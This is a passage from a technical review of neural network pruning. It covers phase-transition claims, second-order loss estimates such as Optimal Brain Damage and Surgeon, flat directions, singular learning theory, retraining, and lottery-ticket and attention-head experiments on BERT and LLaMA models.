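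### Smooth decline or phase transition?

Many researchers think the drop is more than a gradual bend. *Breaking the Compression Barrier* (2026) describes cliffs in VGG-16 and a vision transformer under several pruning methods, argues that they are a general feature of extreme compression, and traces the collapse to a small number of components. Since the cliffs appear under several methods, no single method is to blame. But the smooth formula also gives a steep drop when performance is plotted against sparsity, so the cliffs alone don't show whether the drop is more than a gradual bend.

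Some physicists have proposed that pruning causes a phase transition, an abrupt change in a system's behaviour at a particular point, as when a magnet heated past a certain temperature loses its magnetism. In a first-order transition, some measured quantity jumps. In a second-order transition, it falls continuously to zero as a power of the distance from the critical point. The exponent is often the same for very different materials, which physicists call universality. The alternative to a phase transition is a crossover, which may be fast but has no critical point.

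Strictly, only an infinitely large system has a phase transition, and in a finite one the change is always a little rounded. Physicists therefore use a test called finite-size scaling, which compares systems of several sizes. If there is a true transition, the change gets sharper as the system grows, in a way that identifies one critical point.

Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, argue for a second-order phase transition. They trained a four-layer fully connected network and a five-layer convolutional one, each on two datasets of small images in ten classes, MNIST (handwritten digits) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). They then removed the smallest weights in 5,000 equal steps, retraining after each. Unlike Frankle and Carbin, they never rewound the weights, so the remaining ones could keep adapting.

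Pruning removed up to 98% of the networks' connections with little loss of performance. On MNIST, the fully connected network's performance collapsed when fewer than 1% of its connections were left. On KMNIST, it declined more smoothly and collapsed near 1.2%. The surviving weights barely changed between steps until near the collapse, when they changed a lot, mainly in the last layer.

Pesce and colleagues tracked the accuracy and a second quantity, the prediction entropy. If f_i is the share of test images that the network assigns to class i, the prediction entropy is −Σ f_i log f_i. It is highest when the network uses all ten classes equally often, as it should on a balanced test set, and it is zero when the network gives every image the same answer. Near the collapse they fitted both quantities to power laws,

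accuracy ∝ (d − d_c)^μ and prediction entropy ∝ (d − d_c)^θ,

where d_c is the critical density and μ and θ are the critical exponents. They found the exponents to be qualitatively consistent with one another and suggest that the networks belong to one universality class.

These fits show that the final collapse is steep and that a critical power law can describe it, but they don't show that a critical point exists. Pesce and colleagues tested four combinations of network and dataset, and the results for the fully connected network on KMNIST fluctuated too much to determine an exponent. That leaves three cases to support a universal law, only one of them on KMNIST. The network in the failed case also declined visibly more smoothly, so it is where a test of the power law would be most useful. With 5,000 equal steps, only about 50 measurements fall in the last 1% of the weights. A fit has to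 estimate both the critical density and the exponent from these, so a small error in one shifts the other.

Pesce and colleagues compared different networks, but finite-size scaling requires a range of sizes of the same network. Rosenfeld and colleagues did vary the size, though for a different purpose. In their data, the decline moved to lower densities as the networks grew but kept about the same slope on logarithmic axes. I take this as mild evidence for a crossover in the part of the curve they measured. They rarely sampled densities near the collapse as closely as Pesce and colleagues did, so they could have missed a transition at the very end.

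Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, come closer to a proper test. They also used MNIST, with networks of two to five hidden layers and 50 to 200 neurons per layer. They switched off randomly chosen neurons (dropout) instead of removing the smallest weights, and varied the share switched off during training separately from the share switched off during testing. Because they drew a new random set of neurons on every pass, they measured how well a trained network survives random damage, not how well a fixed sub-network performs.

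Pan and colleagues used the number of training images, from 10,000 to 60,000, as their measure of size. When they switched off 10% of the neurons in training and less than about 60% in testing, more training images lowered the loss on new images. Above that, more images raised it. The curves for the different amounts of data crossed near 60%, which is a sign researchers look for in a phase transition. When Pan and colleagues stretched the horizontal axis of each curve by an amount that depended on the number of images, the curves fell roughly on top of one another. The best match put the critical point at 60%, give or take 2 percentage points.

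The proposed transition is a variant of the Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, which physicists know from thin magnetic films and which sharpens only with the logarithm of the system's size. The fitted exponent was between 0.8 and 1.0 rather than the standard 0.5. With that exponent, going from 10,000 to 60,000 images should make the critical region only about 20% narrower, which is a small effect to base the claim on. The curves also matched only loosely, with a mismatch score of 26.6 at best, where a score near 1 would mean that they agree within their measurement errors. An ordinary second-order transition fitted nearly as well.

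The accuracy of these networks fell from nearly 100% to the 10% expected from guessing, but so gradually that Pan and colleagues could not locate a critical point from it. If there is a transition, it shows in whether extra training data helps or hurts. The accuracy curve, which people who prune networks usually plot, has no visible break there.

The best evidence for a real jump comes from outside ordinary machine learning. In *Connectivity determines the capability of sparse neural network quantum states*, Barton, Carrasquilla and colleagues (2025) trained networks to represent the lowest-energy state of quantum magnets and pruned them iteratively. They found the same three regions that Rosenfeld and colleagues had found. For shallow networks of different widths, the curves coincided in the power-law region and the high plateau when plotted against the number of remaining weights. Only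 the low plateau depended on the network's initial size.

Because such a network's output is a physical state, Barton and colleagues could test each sub-network for the properties that distinguish one phase of matter from another. In shallow networks, they found signs of a first-order transition where the high-error plateau begins. They found no clear sign of one at the first bend, but they leave open the possibility of a separate phase between the two plateaus. If this holds for other networks, the transition comes after most of the accuracy is lost, so it would explain little about the threshold, which lies at the start of the decline.

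The evidence for language models is thinner. *Compression Laws for Large Language Models* (Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments that removed whole parts of eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Loss on test text rose with the square of the share removed, and task performance fell linearly. The quadratic curve starts out flat, since removing 10% raises the loss only a twenty-fifth as much as removing 50%, but it has no critical point. The linear decline has neither a flat start nor a critical point. Laws measured under structured pruning may not hold for unstructured pruning, but these are hard to reconcile with a universal phase transition.

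Removing whole layers, by contrast, can make performance collapse abruptly. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) finds that the collapse comes when pruning reaches the layers before the one where a model's answer is settled, and that the share of layers removed by that point differs from model to model. The steep drop therefore reflects which layers have been removed.

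Physicists have also tried to predict the critical share in language models without pruning them. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) summarizes an earlier method by the same group, which computes a quantity analogous to free energy from the activations of the unpruned network and finds the critical share from the extrema, inflection points and changes of curvature in its profile. The group tested the method on networks up to BERT, T5 and GPT-2 and reports that it is up to 550 times faster than repeated pruning runs. The method would be useful whether or not the drop is a true transition, because a smooth curve can also have an inflection point. The worked curve has one at a density of 1.4% on logarithmic axes.

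*Scalpel and Brush* reports a new experiment in which an AI agent pruned a small language model. Correctness dropped at the largest mask, which removed 22%. The paper does not treat this as proof of a general threshold, because masks of different sizes also differed in which neurons they removed and how they spread the cuts over the layers.

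## Why removing the first weights costs so little

The formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues describes the flat part of the pruning curve but doesn't explain it. An older argument explains it using only the facts that training has stopped near a minimum of the loss and that many of the trained weights are small. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) used the first fact to estimate how much removing each weight would increase the loss, without having to remove it.

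### The second-order estimate

Suppose that each weight wᵢ of a trained network changes by a small amount δᵢ. A Taylor expansion gives the change in the loss E:

ΔE = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss along weight i, and hᵢᵢ is the curvature, the rate at which that slope changes. The number hᵢⱼ measures how much a change in weight j changes the slope along weight i. The h's form a table called the Hessian. For the network of 2,578 weights that Le Cun and colleagues studied, the Hessian has about 6.5 million entries. For BERT it would have about 10¹⁶, so nobody computes it in full.

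Le Cun and colleagues kept only the curvature term. At a minimum every slope is zero, so the slope term vanishes. They ignored the interactions between weights, which makes the cost of removing several weights the sum of their separate costs. They also assumed that the loss is close to quadratic near the minimum and dropped the higher-order terms. Removing a weight means changing it by −wᵢ, so what remains is

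ΔE ≈ ½ Σ hᵢᵢwᵢ², summed over the removed weights.

Optimal Brain Damage calls a single weight's share of this sum, ½hw², its saliency. Because the weight is squared, removing one that is a tenth as large raises the loss by a hundredth as much, if the curvature is the same. In the toy network with weights 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6, the squares are 0.64, 0.0025, 0.09 and 0.36. If all four have the same curvature, removing the smaller two raises the loss by 8.5% of what removing all four would. With equal curvatures, ranking weights by saliency is the same as ranking them by size, so magnitude pruning amounts to Optimal Brain Damage with the curvatures left out.

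Le Cun and colleagues tested the estimate on a network that read handwritten digits from postal codes. They deleted weights in order of saliency and compared the predicted loss with the actual loss. The two agreed until about 800 weights, or 30%, were gone, after which the actual loss rose faster than predicted. Deleting by magnitude raised the loss considerably more than deleting by saliency, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve did not fit on the same chart.

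### An example with normally distributed weights

The second fact, that many weights are small, determines how long the flat stretch lasts. Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning vs Quantization*, note that many weights in neural networks roughly follow a normal distribution. Suppose that all the weights of a network do, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that they all have the same curvature. The estimated cost of pruning is then proportional to the sum of the squares of the removed weights. If a share s of the weights lies between −t and t, magnitude pruning at sparsity s removes this share of the total squared magnitude:

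R(s) = s − 2tφ(t),

where φ is the density of the normal distribution. Random pruning at sparsity s removes, on average, the share s.

| Weights removed | Squared magnitude removed, smallest first | Squared magnitude removed, at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% | 10% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 30% |
| 50% | 7% | 50% |
| 70% | 22% | 70% |
| 90% | 56% | 90% |

Kuzmin and colleagues give a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.6 decibels at 75% pruning, which means that 28% of the squared magnitude is gone. The formula also gives 28%.

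The first column of results has the shape of a pruning curve, while the second has no flat start. For small s, R(s) is close to πs³/6, so doubling the number of removed weights multiplies R(s) by about eight, because there are twice as many of them and the largest is twice as big, which makes its square four times as big. Each further weight adds more to R(s) than the one before. At 68% sparsity, the next weight adds as much as the average weight of the intact network would, and at 90% it adds 2.7 times as much. The curve steepens throughout with no critical point, which fits the view that performance declines smoothly.

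BERT's accuracies roughly fit this. If its weights were normally distributed, the smaller half would hold 7% of the squared magnitude, and removing it should do about as much harm as removing a random 7% of the weights. Removing the smaller half lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.0 points, and removing a random 10% lowered it by 0.8. Removing the smallest 70% should do about as much harm as removing a random 22%. It lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, compared with 2.4 for a random 20%. The match is poorer at 90%, where removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 13.8 points, while removing a random 50%, with nearly as much squared magnitude, lowered it by only 8.3. A closer match would be surprising, since Gordon and colleagues trained each pruned network a little further and measured accuracy, which need not follow the loss.

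Distributions with more extreme values than the normal distribution have a longer flat stretch, because a few large weights make up more of the total squared magnitude. In a Laplace distribution, for example, the smallest 50% of the weights make up only 3.3% of the total, and the smallest 90% make up 40%.

### Interactions between weights

The estimate treats each removal as if the other weights made no difference. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found that this was wrong in every problem they tried, since many of the interaction terms were as large as the curvatures. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps the whole Hessian H. When it removes a weight w_q, it also moves all the other weights to wherever the loss is then lowest. The best adjustment and the remaining cost are

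δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q and ΔE = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq),

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, [H⁻¹]_qq its entry for weight q, and e_q a vector with a one in place q and zeros elsewhere. When there are no interactions, this reduces to ½hw² and the other weights stay where they are.

For example, two weights, 0.3 and 0.6, might receive similar inputs. The loss has a curvature of 1 for each weight, and the interaction between them is 0.8. Removing the 0.3 weight raises the loss by 0.045 if the other weight stays the same. If the other weight increases to 0.84, the loss rises by only 0.016, because that weight now supplies most of what the first one did.

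Interactions can also make the loss rise more. Removing both weights raises the loss by 0.369, while the increases from removing each one alone add up to only 0.225. If the second weight were −0.6, removing both would raise the loss by 0.081, less than the 0.18 from removing the −0.6 alone, because the two had mostly been cancelling each other. In *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022) use such cancellations by starting from a set of weights to remove and swapping weights in and out as long as this lowers the estimated loss increase from removing the whole set. This beat other selection methods at high sparsity. They suspect that magnitude pruning has stayed competitive for so long because the methods meant to replace it judged each weight alone.

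Hassibi and Stork compared three pruning methods on a network of nine weights that computes XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each deleted a different weight. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still solve the problem, and no amount of further training repaired the other two. On three small benchmarks built from logical rules, Optimal Brain Surgeon kept 14, 15 and 4 weights, where an earlier network needed 58, 39 and 39 for the same accuracy. Hassibi and Stork concluded that it is "simply wishful thinking" to expect retraining to make up for many wrong deletions. That holds for a network with no weights to spare, but it has turned out to be too pessimistic for large networks.

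### Large cuts and unequal curvature

A Taylor expansion is accurate only near the point where it is computed, and removing many weights at once moves the network far from that point. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* by pruning three image networks, the smallest with 260,000 weights, in up to 140 steps and recomputing the saliencies after each one. The loss rose much less when they used more steps. When they used Optimal Brain Damage in a single step, without limiting the size of the change to the weights, the loss diverged in all five runs.

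Pruning in small steps breaks another assumption, that the network sits at a minimum of the loss, because the first cut moves it away from one. Laurent and colleagues therefore put the slope term back into the estimate, and this version preserved the loss better than Optimal Brain Damage did. But methods that preserved the loss better did not reliably produce better networks after fine-tuning, so the estimate is a better guide to the damage than to how well the network can recover from it.

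The normal-weights example also assumed equal curvature, but curvature in real networks is far from equal. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the typical size of a weight differs greatly between parts of OPT-125M, a small language model. When all the weights were ranked together, magnitude pruning at 70% sparsity nearly emptied some of the matrices in the attention layers and left others almost whole. Small weights in one matrix can matter as much as large ones in another. In the extreme case, removing a single weight can ruin a large language model's performance.

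Estimating the curvature corrects for much of this. Adam, the usual training algorithm, already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and Jang and colleagues used this average to approximate the curvature with little extra computation. At 90% sparsity with retraining, ranking all the weights together by size gave a perplexity of 54.8, and ranking them within each matrix gave 47.6. Including the curvature made the scores comparable across the network, and ranking all the weights together then gave the lower perplexity, 43.8 against 44.5.

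### Flat directions

So far, removing weights has had little effect because the weights were small. A network can also have flat directions, which are combinations of weights that can change by a large amount without affecting its output. In the example of the two weights, if the interaction is raised from 0.8 to 1, both weights receive the same input. Only their sum then matters, so one can rise by any amount if the other falls by the same amount. The 0.3 can therefore be set to zero without changing the output if the 0.6 becomes 0.9.

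Another flat direction exists in every network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights into such a unit, along with its bias, and halving all the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. This direction doesn't help with pruning, because it rescales weights without bringing any to zero. Pruning can move only along the axes, removing one weight or one unit at a time, so a network may have many flat directions but few weights that are safe to remove.

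In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) measure how many directions in weight space a trained network needs to keep its performance. Their loss is the average squared difference between the outputs of the trained network and those of the same network with changed weights, on a fixed set of inputs. This loss is zero at the trained weights, and its Hessian there shows which directions change the outputs most. They rank the directions by curvature, rebuild the weights from the top k, and test the resulting network. The behavioral recovery rank is the smallest k that brings performance back to within a chosen tolerance.

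In their main experiment, Matveev and colleagues generated data with a "teacher" network of ten hidden neurons and trained "student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden neurons to copy it, so they knew how much capacity the task required. Each additional neuron gives a student 21 more weights. It raised the recovery rank by 10.8 directions below the teacher's width, but by only 1.7 above it. When the researchers estimated from the data the width at which this slope changed, they got 9.5, close to the teacher's ten.

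Pruning did not remove this redundancy. Matveev and colleagues pruned the same students without retraining, using magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and the removal of whole neurons, and counted the weights each method had to keep to stay within the same tolerance. All three counts kept growing past the teacher's width. Ranking the directions by their estimated effect on the loss cut the recovery rank by about half, and all three methods kept more weights than this lower rank at every width. The students had directions they did not need, but those directions mix weights from all the neurons, so deleting individual weights could not take advantage of them.

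Part of the gap came from not adjusting the remaining weights. When Matveev and colleagues recomputed the best output layer after each removal, as Optimal Brain Surgeon would, the number of weights left after removing whole neurons no longer grew with the student's width. The other two methods still kept more weights in wider students.

The recovery rank measures the network but does not compress it, since each direction contains as many numbers as the network has weights. When the tolerance was very tight, the rank no longer levelled off as networks grew. On handwritten digits, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, from 26,506 to 152,970, although accuracy hardly changed from 64 hidden neurons per layer upwards. These networks may still have been using the added width, or the measure may depend on how training used it. Matveev and colleagues trained only one network of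 each size, so the digits experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Compressibility and singular learning theory

Curvature doesn't fully measure flatness. If the loss grows as w⁴ along some direction, its curvature at the minimum is zero, just as in a direction that has no effect, but a large enough change still raises the loss. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same behaviour, measures flatness by volume instead. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings around the trained one that raise the loss by no more than ε. For small ε, and apart from a logarithmic factor, V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

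With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so the exponent λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect on the loss, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. For a single weight with loss w⁴, λ is ¼. A network with d weights and no flat directions would have λ = d/2, and flatness of any kind lowers it.

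Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ to compression through quantization, which stores each weight as one of a limited number of values. Rounding moves the weights to the nearest point on a grid. If the cells of the grid have to fit inside the volume V(ε), the number of bits needed per weight is about

b ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

A network with a lower λ should therefore survive coarser rounding.

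They tested this on the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion weights and come with published copies from many stages of training. For each copy, they estimated λ by sampling weight settings near the trained one, then found the fewest values each weight could take without raising the loss by more than 0.5. After they left out some of the stages, the two quantities rose together nearly linearly, with an R² of at least 0.98 for every model.

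The correlation is strong, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. Both quantities rise steadily during training, so they would also correlate with anything else that does. A tolerance of 0.5 is generous, since it allows perplexity to rise by about 65%. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the fits use the number of values itself. The two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

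The connection with λ is still untested for pruning. Urdshals and colleagues removed randomly chosen attention heads from the same models and retrained them for 1,000 steps, but the resulting curves were so uneven that the team did not compare them with λ. The unevenness may be due more to the random choice of heads than to a flaw in the theory, because most of BERT's heads score low on measures of importance while a few score high.

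### What retraining adds

After pruning, the remaining weights are no longer at a minimum of the loss, and further training moves them towards one. In the two-weight example, removing the 0.3 weight gives the loss a slope along the other weight, and gradient descent raises that weight from 0.6 to 0.84, the value that Optimal Brain Surgeon computes in one step. Retraining thus adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones without inverting a Hessian. It can also compensate better than Optimal Brain Surgeon, because it uses the gradient of the actual loss rather than a quadratic approximation.

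In Le Cun and colleagues' digit network, retraining doubled the share of weights that could be removed with almost no change in error, from 30%, where the estimate had begun to fail, to 60%. This held on both the training data and new digits.

Jang and colleagues made the comparison on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights and a perplexity of 5.47 before pruning. They pruned it in one shot by magnitude and with SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights layer by layer in the manner of Optimal Brain Surgeon. They then retrained the pruned models on 524 million tokens (words or pieces of words), keeping the masks fixed.

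| Weights removed | Method | Perplexity without retraining | Perplexity with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Magnitude | 44,000 | 7.72 |
| 70% | SparseGPT | 26.0 | 7.74 |
| 90% | Magnitude | undefined | 13.2 |
| 90% | SparseGPT | 1,514 | 13.4 |

A perplexity of 44,000 is worse than guessing at random among the model's 32,000 tokens. Without repair after pruning, this model's performance can't be predicted from the estimate that the smallest 70% of normally distributed weights hold only 22% of the squared magnitude. After retraining, however, the two methods perform equally well, so magnitude pruning's mask was about as good as the other method's, and the damage lay in how the remaining weights worked together. Some of that damage is easy to undo. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) reports lower perplexity at 50% sparsity from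 a simple statistical correction of the kept weights, without retraining.

Retraining turned a collapse into a moderate decline, but the retrained model's perplexity at 70% sparsity is still 41% above the original, so it is already past the flat region. The flat region is easier to see on the much smaller OPT-125M, whose perplexity is 27.6 before pruning. According to *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026), pruning this model to 50% sparsity raises its perplexity to 200 with one-shot magnitude pruning, to 37 with SparseGPT, and to only 30.8 with a method that prunes gradually and adjusts the kept weights. Jang and colleagues' own gradual method reaches the same 30.8 at 70% sparsity.

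Pruning in small steps helps because, as Laurent and colleagues found, each step stays within the range where the estimate is accurate. Retraining between steps then brings the network back towards a minimum. On LLaMA-2-7B at 90% sparsity, Jang and colleagues reached a perplexity of 11.6 when they raised the sparsity gradually during training, and 14.1 when they made the whole cut at the start with the same saliency. Gradual pruning takes more compute, with a run to 95% sparsity taking about ten hours on four GPUs, while SparseGPT alone needed a quarter of an hour on one.

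In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the kept weights still matter after retraining on this scale, or whether the extra data would teach a small network just as well from random weights. They trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, removed half of its weights with SparseGPT and retrained it on 50 billion more. They also trained a network of the same size from random weights on the same 50 billion. The pruned model reached a perplexity of 8.4 and averaged 67.5% on eight question-answering tests, compared with 10.5 and 61.9% for the network trained from random weights. Training that network on all 250 billion tokens closed most but not quite all of the gap. At 50% sparsity, then, it would take about five times as much training data to replace the knowledge in the kept weights. When Xu and colleagues removed whole layers instead, the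 pruned model's advantage shrank as they cut more and had almost vanished at 81%.

Perplexity can also make the recovery look more complete than it is. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026) examines a pattern that keeps two of every four neighbouring weights, which some chips can process faster. One-shot pruning to this pattern more than doubled perplexity and cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, to a few percent. In one model, retraining on a billion tokens reversed almost all of the rise in perplexity but recovered only a quarter of the lost accuracy. Accuracy jumped within the first quarter of the run and then barely moved while perplexity kept improving. Another model did recover its reasoning after its developers retrained it for much longer and on different data.

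## How sub-networks of equal size come to differ

A pruning curve usually shows one sub-network at each size, so it hides how much sub-networks of equal size differ in performance. These differences were already large in Gordon and colleagues' comparison of magnitude and random pruning. Four studies published between 2020 and 2024 examined them more closely in BERT and a few similar models. At first sight the studies disagree, since one found that only well-chosen sub-networks keep up with the full model and another found that random ones do almost as well. The models are old and had at most a few hundred million weights, which is small by present standards, so the scores are outdated. Newer work has tested some of the conclusions on larger models.

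### Chosen and random weights in BERT

Chen and colleagues searched for winning tickets in BERT on eleven tasks. Nine came from GLUE, and the other two were SQuAD, a question-answering test, and predicting hidden words, as in BERT's pretraining. They used iterative magnitude pruning, removing 10% of the remaining weights in each round and rewinding the rest to their pretrained values. At that rate, it takes about 12 rounds to reach 70% sparsity and 22 to reach 90%.

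For comparison, they trained sub-networks of the same size that had the pretrained weights but a random mask, and others that had the ticket's mask but new random weights. These are the sparsest winning tickets they found for six of the tasks:

| Task | Sparsity | Full BERT | Winning ticket | Random mask | Ticket's mask, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
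| QQP | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| QNLI | 70% | 89.1 | 88.9 | 61.9 | 60.5 |
| SST-2 | 60% | 92.1 | 91.9 | 83.1 | 80.2 |
| CoLA | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| SQuAD | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 |

The CoLA score here is a correlation multiplied by 100, so a network that gives every sentence the same label scores zero. The SQuAD score measures how much the network's answer overlaps with the correct one.

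On MNLI, the ticket does as well as the full model with 30% of its weights. Using a random mask instead lowers the score by 15 points, and using random weights lowers it by 21. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, the score was 70.1. That is better than with new random weights, so the mix of large and small weights in each layer helps a little, but most of the benefit comes from each weight being in its original position.

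Random masks performed nearly as well as chosen ones only at 10% to 20% sparsity, if at all. At higher sparsity, the gap can widen abruptly. On SQuAD, a random sub-network scored 85.7 at 20% sparsity and 31.8 at 40%.

BERT's winning tickets range from 40% to 90% sparsity, but the evidence for the top of that range is weak. Only QQP and WNLI reached 90%. WNLI is a tiny GLUE task with 640 training examples, on which full BERT scored 54.9, about what it would get by always giving the more common answer. A random sub-network scored 53.5, so pruning had no real performance to remove. The QQP result depends on the success criterion. Chen and colleagues counted a sub-network as a winning ticket if the full model's score lay within one standard deviation of the sub-network's. When they required a score at least as high as the full model's, the highest sparsity at which they found a winning ticket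 fell on nine of the eleven tasks, including from 90% to 70% on QQP and from 40% to 20% on SQuAD.

Rewinding to a point after the start of training, which tickets in other large networks have usually needed, did not notably improve BERT's.

### Which masks transfer between tasks

Finding a ticket takes many training runs, so it would help if one mask worked for several tasks. Chen and colleagues took the mask they had found on each task at 70% sparsity, restored the pretrained weights and fine-tuned the sub-network on each of the other tasks. They then checked whether it did as well on each task as that task's own mask.

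Only three of the eleven masks transferred to more than two other tasks. The failures were often small, though. If one allows a loss of 2.5 points, seven masks transferred to at least half of the other tasks. Masks from tasks with many training examples tended to transfer better. The MNLI mask (393,000 examples) transferred to four tasks, the MRPC mask (3,700 examples) to one, and the WNLI mask to none.

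The mask from guessing hidden words transferred to every task, and Chen and colleagues call it universal. At 70% sparsity, this means it did at least as well as each task's own mask, though sometimes much worse than the full model. On CoLA it scored 46.7, compared with 39.4 for CoLA's own mask and 54.5 for full BERT. At the lower sparsities where CoLA and MRPC have winning tickets, it scored 2.2 points below the task's own mask on CoLA and 1.5 points below on MRPC. It was also 1.5 points behind on QQP at 90% sparsity. On the other seven tasks, it was at most a point behind.

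The hidden-word mask may do well because hidden-word training has far more examples than any other task. Chen and colleagues tested this by cutting the number of examples to match the target task's. With only 8,576 examples, the number in CoLA, the hidden-word mask still scored 44.2 on CoLA, nearly five points above CoLA's own mask. The kind of task therefore seems to matter more than the amount of data. BERT got its pretrained weights by learning to guess hidden words, so training on that task again is a natural way to find out which weights hold general knowledge. Removing the smallest pretrained weights without this extra training gave a mask that matched the tasks' own masks in only four cases.

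The masks for the ordinary tasks transferred surprisingly poorly, given that they had more than 90% of their removed weights in common. Part of the reason may be that most of the weights are removed, so two masks can overlap less in the weights they keep than in the weights they remove. At 70% sparsity, two masks that share 90% of their removed weights can still differ in up to 23% of the weights they keep, because the removed weights they don't share amount to 7% of all weights, and each mask keeps only 30%.

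### Chosen and random attention heads

BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a feed-forward block, a small two-layer network that processes every word separately. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, compared the removal of single weights with the removal of whole heads and blocks. They chose the weights by magnitude. For the heads and blocks they needed another measure, so they multiplied each one's output by a switch ξ, which is 1 when the part is on and 0 when it is off. The importance of a part is

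I = average over examples of |∂L/∂ξ|,

where L is the loss on one example. It estimates how strongly the loss reacts when someone starts to turn the part off. Taking the absolute value for each example keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling.

Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each GLUE task and removed the least important parts, little by little, for as long as the score stayed above 90% of the full model's. What remained was the "good" sub-network. They compared it with a random one of the same size and with a "bad" one, which they assembled from the parts that pruning had removed, plus random others to reach the same size. They then reset each sub-network to its pretrained weights and fine-tuned it again. The averages over five random seeds, multiplied by 100, were:

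| Task | Full BERT | Weights: good | Weights: random | Weights: bad | Heads and blocks: good | Heads and blocks: random | Heads and blocks: bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84 | 84 | 76 | 62 | 80 | 79 | 80 |
| QNLI | 92 | 91 | 81 | 61 | 89 | 84 | 77 |
| QQP | 91 | 91 | 86 | 78 | 89 | 88 | 82 |
| SST-2 | 93 | 92 | 83 | 82 | 87 | 89 | 86 |
| CoLA | 56 | 54 | 16 | 2 | 50 | 42 | 41 |
| STS-B | 89 | 88 | 24 | 8 | 75 | 79 | 61 |

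(STS-B asks how similar two sentences are. Like CoLA, it uses a correlation as its score.)

Pruning single weights gives a clear ranking of good, random and bad sub-networks, and the good one nearly matches the full model. With heads and blocks, random sub-networks come close to the good ones on most tasks, and on MNLI even the bad one does. Before the second round of fine-tuning, the good sub-network of heads and blocks scored 76 on MNLI and the random one 64, so retraining closed most of that gap.

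The scores behind these averages varied a lot from run to run. The random MNLI sub-networks had a standard deviation of 19 points before retraining and still had one of 8 points afterwards. On STS-B, even the good sub-networks varied by 23 points after retraining, so the order of the last three columns in that row means little.

The set of surviving heads also changed from seed to seed. Prasanna and colleagues measured the agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when selections overlap only as much as chance would produce and 1 when they are identical. Across the five seeds it was between 0.15 and 0.32, depending on the task. All runs started from the same pretrained weights, and the seeds changed only the new output layer and the course of fine-tuning. The selections varied because, at any point in the pruning, most heads and blocks have low importance scores. Many of them could be removed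 next with about equal success, so small differences between runs decide which ones are.

The parts that survived with every seed, called "super-survivors", held about 10% to 26% of the model's weights on most tasks. After retraining, they scored about 10 points below the full model on average. But on six of the nine tasks, random and bad sub-networks of the same size did nearly as well. The surviving heads were no more likely than others to show attention patterns that could reflect grammar or meaning (correlation about 0.02).

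Prasanna and colleagues lean towards the view that even the bad sub-networks work because GLUE tasks are easy enough for almost any sufficiently large model to learn. Their control experiment suggests that this is only part of the reason. The bad sub-networks of heads and blocks averaged 0.67 over all the tasks, about the same as a good model from before BERT, while randomly pruned networks that started from random weights averaged 0.52. The discarded parts of BERT therefore still hold pretrained knowledge, which adds about 15 points.

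### Light cuts that improve the model

In *Super Tickets in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Liang, Zuo and colleagues (2021) also removed heads and feed-forward blocks by importance, but they started with much lighter cuts. They pruned BERT in one shot at each of eight levels, starting with 10% of the heads and 10% of the feed-forward blocks, then reset the remaining parts to their pretrained weights and fine-tuned them. At each level they compared sub-networks made of the most important parts, randomly chosen parts and the least important parts.

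After light pruning, the sub-network of important parts scored higher than the full model. Past a certain point its score fell but stayed above that of the random sub-network. Under the heaviest pruning the two scored the same, and training broke down. The random sub-networks got worse as soon as pruning began, and sub-networks of the least important parts did badly even after light pruning. Liang and colleagues call the turning points a phase transition, by which they mean a change of trend. They did not run the tests physicists use to identify a true transition.

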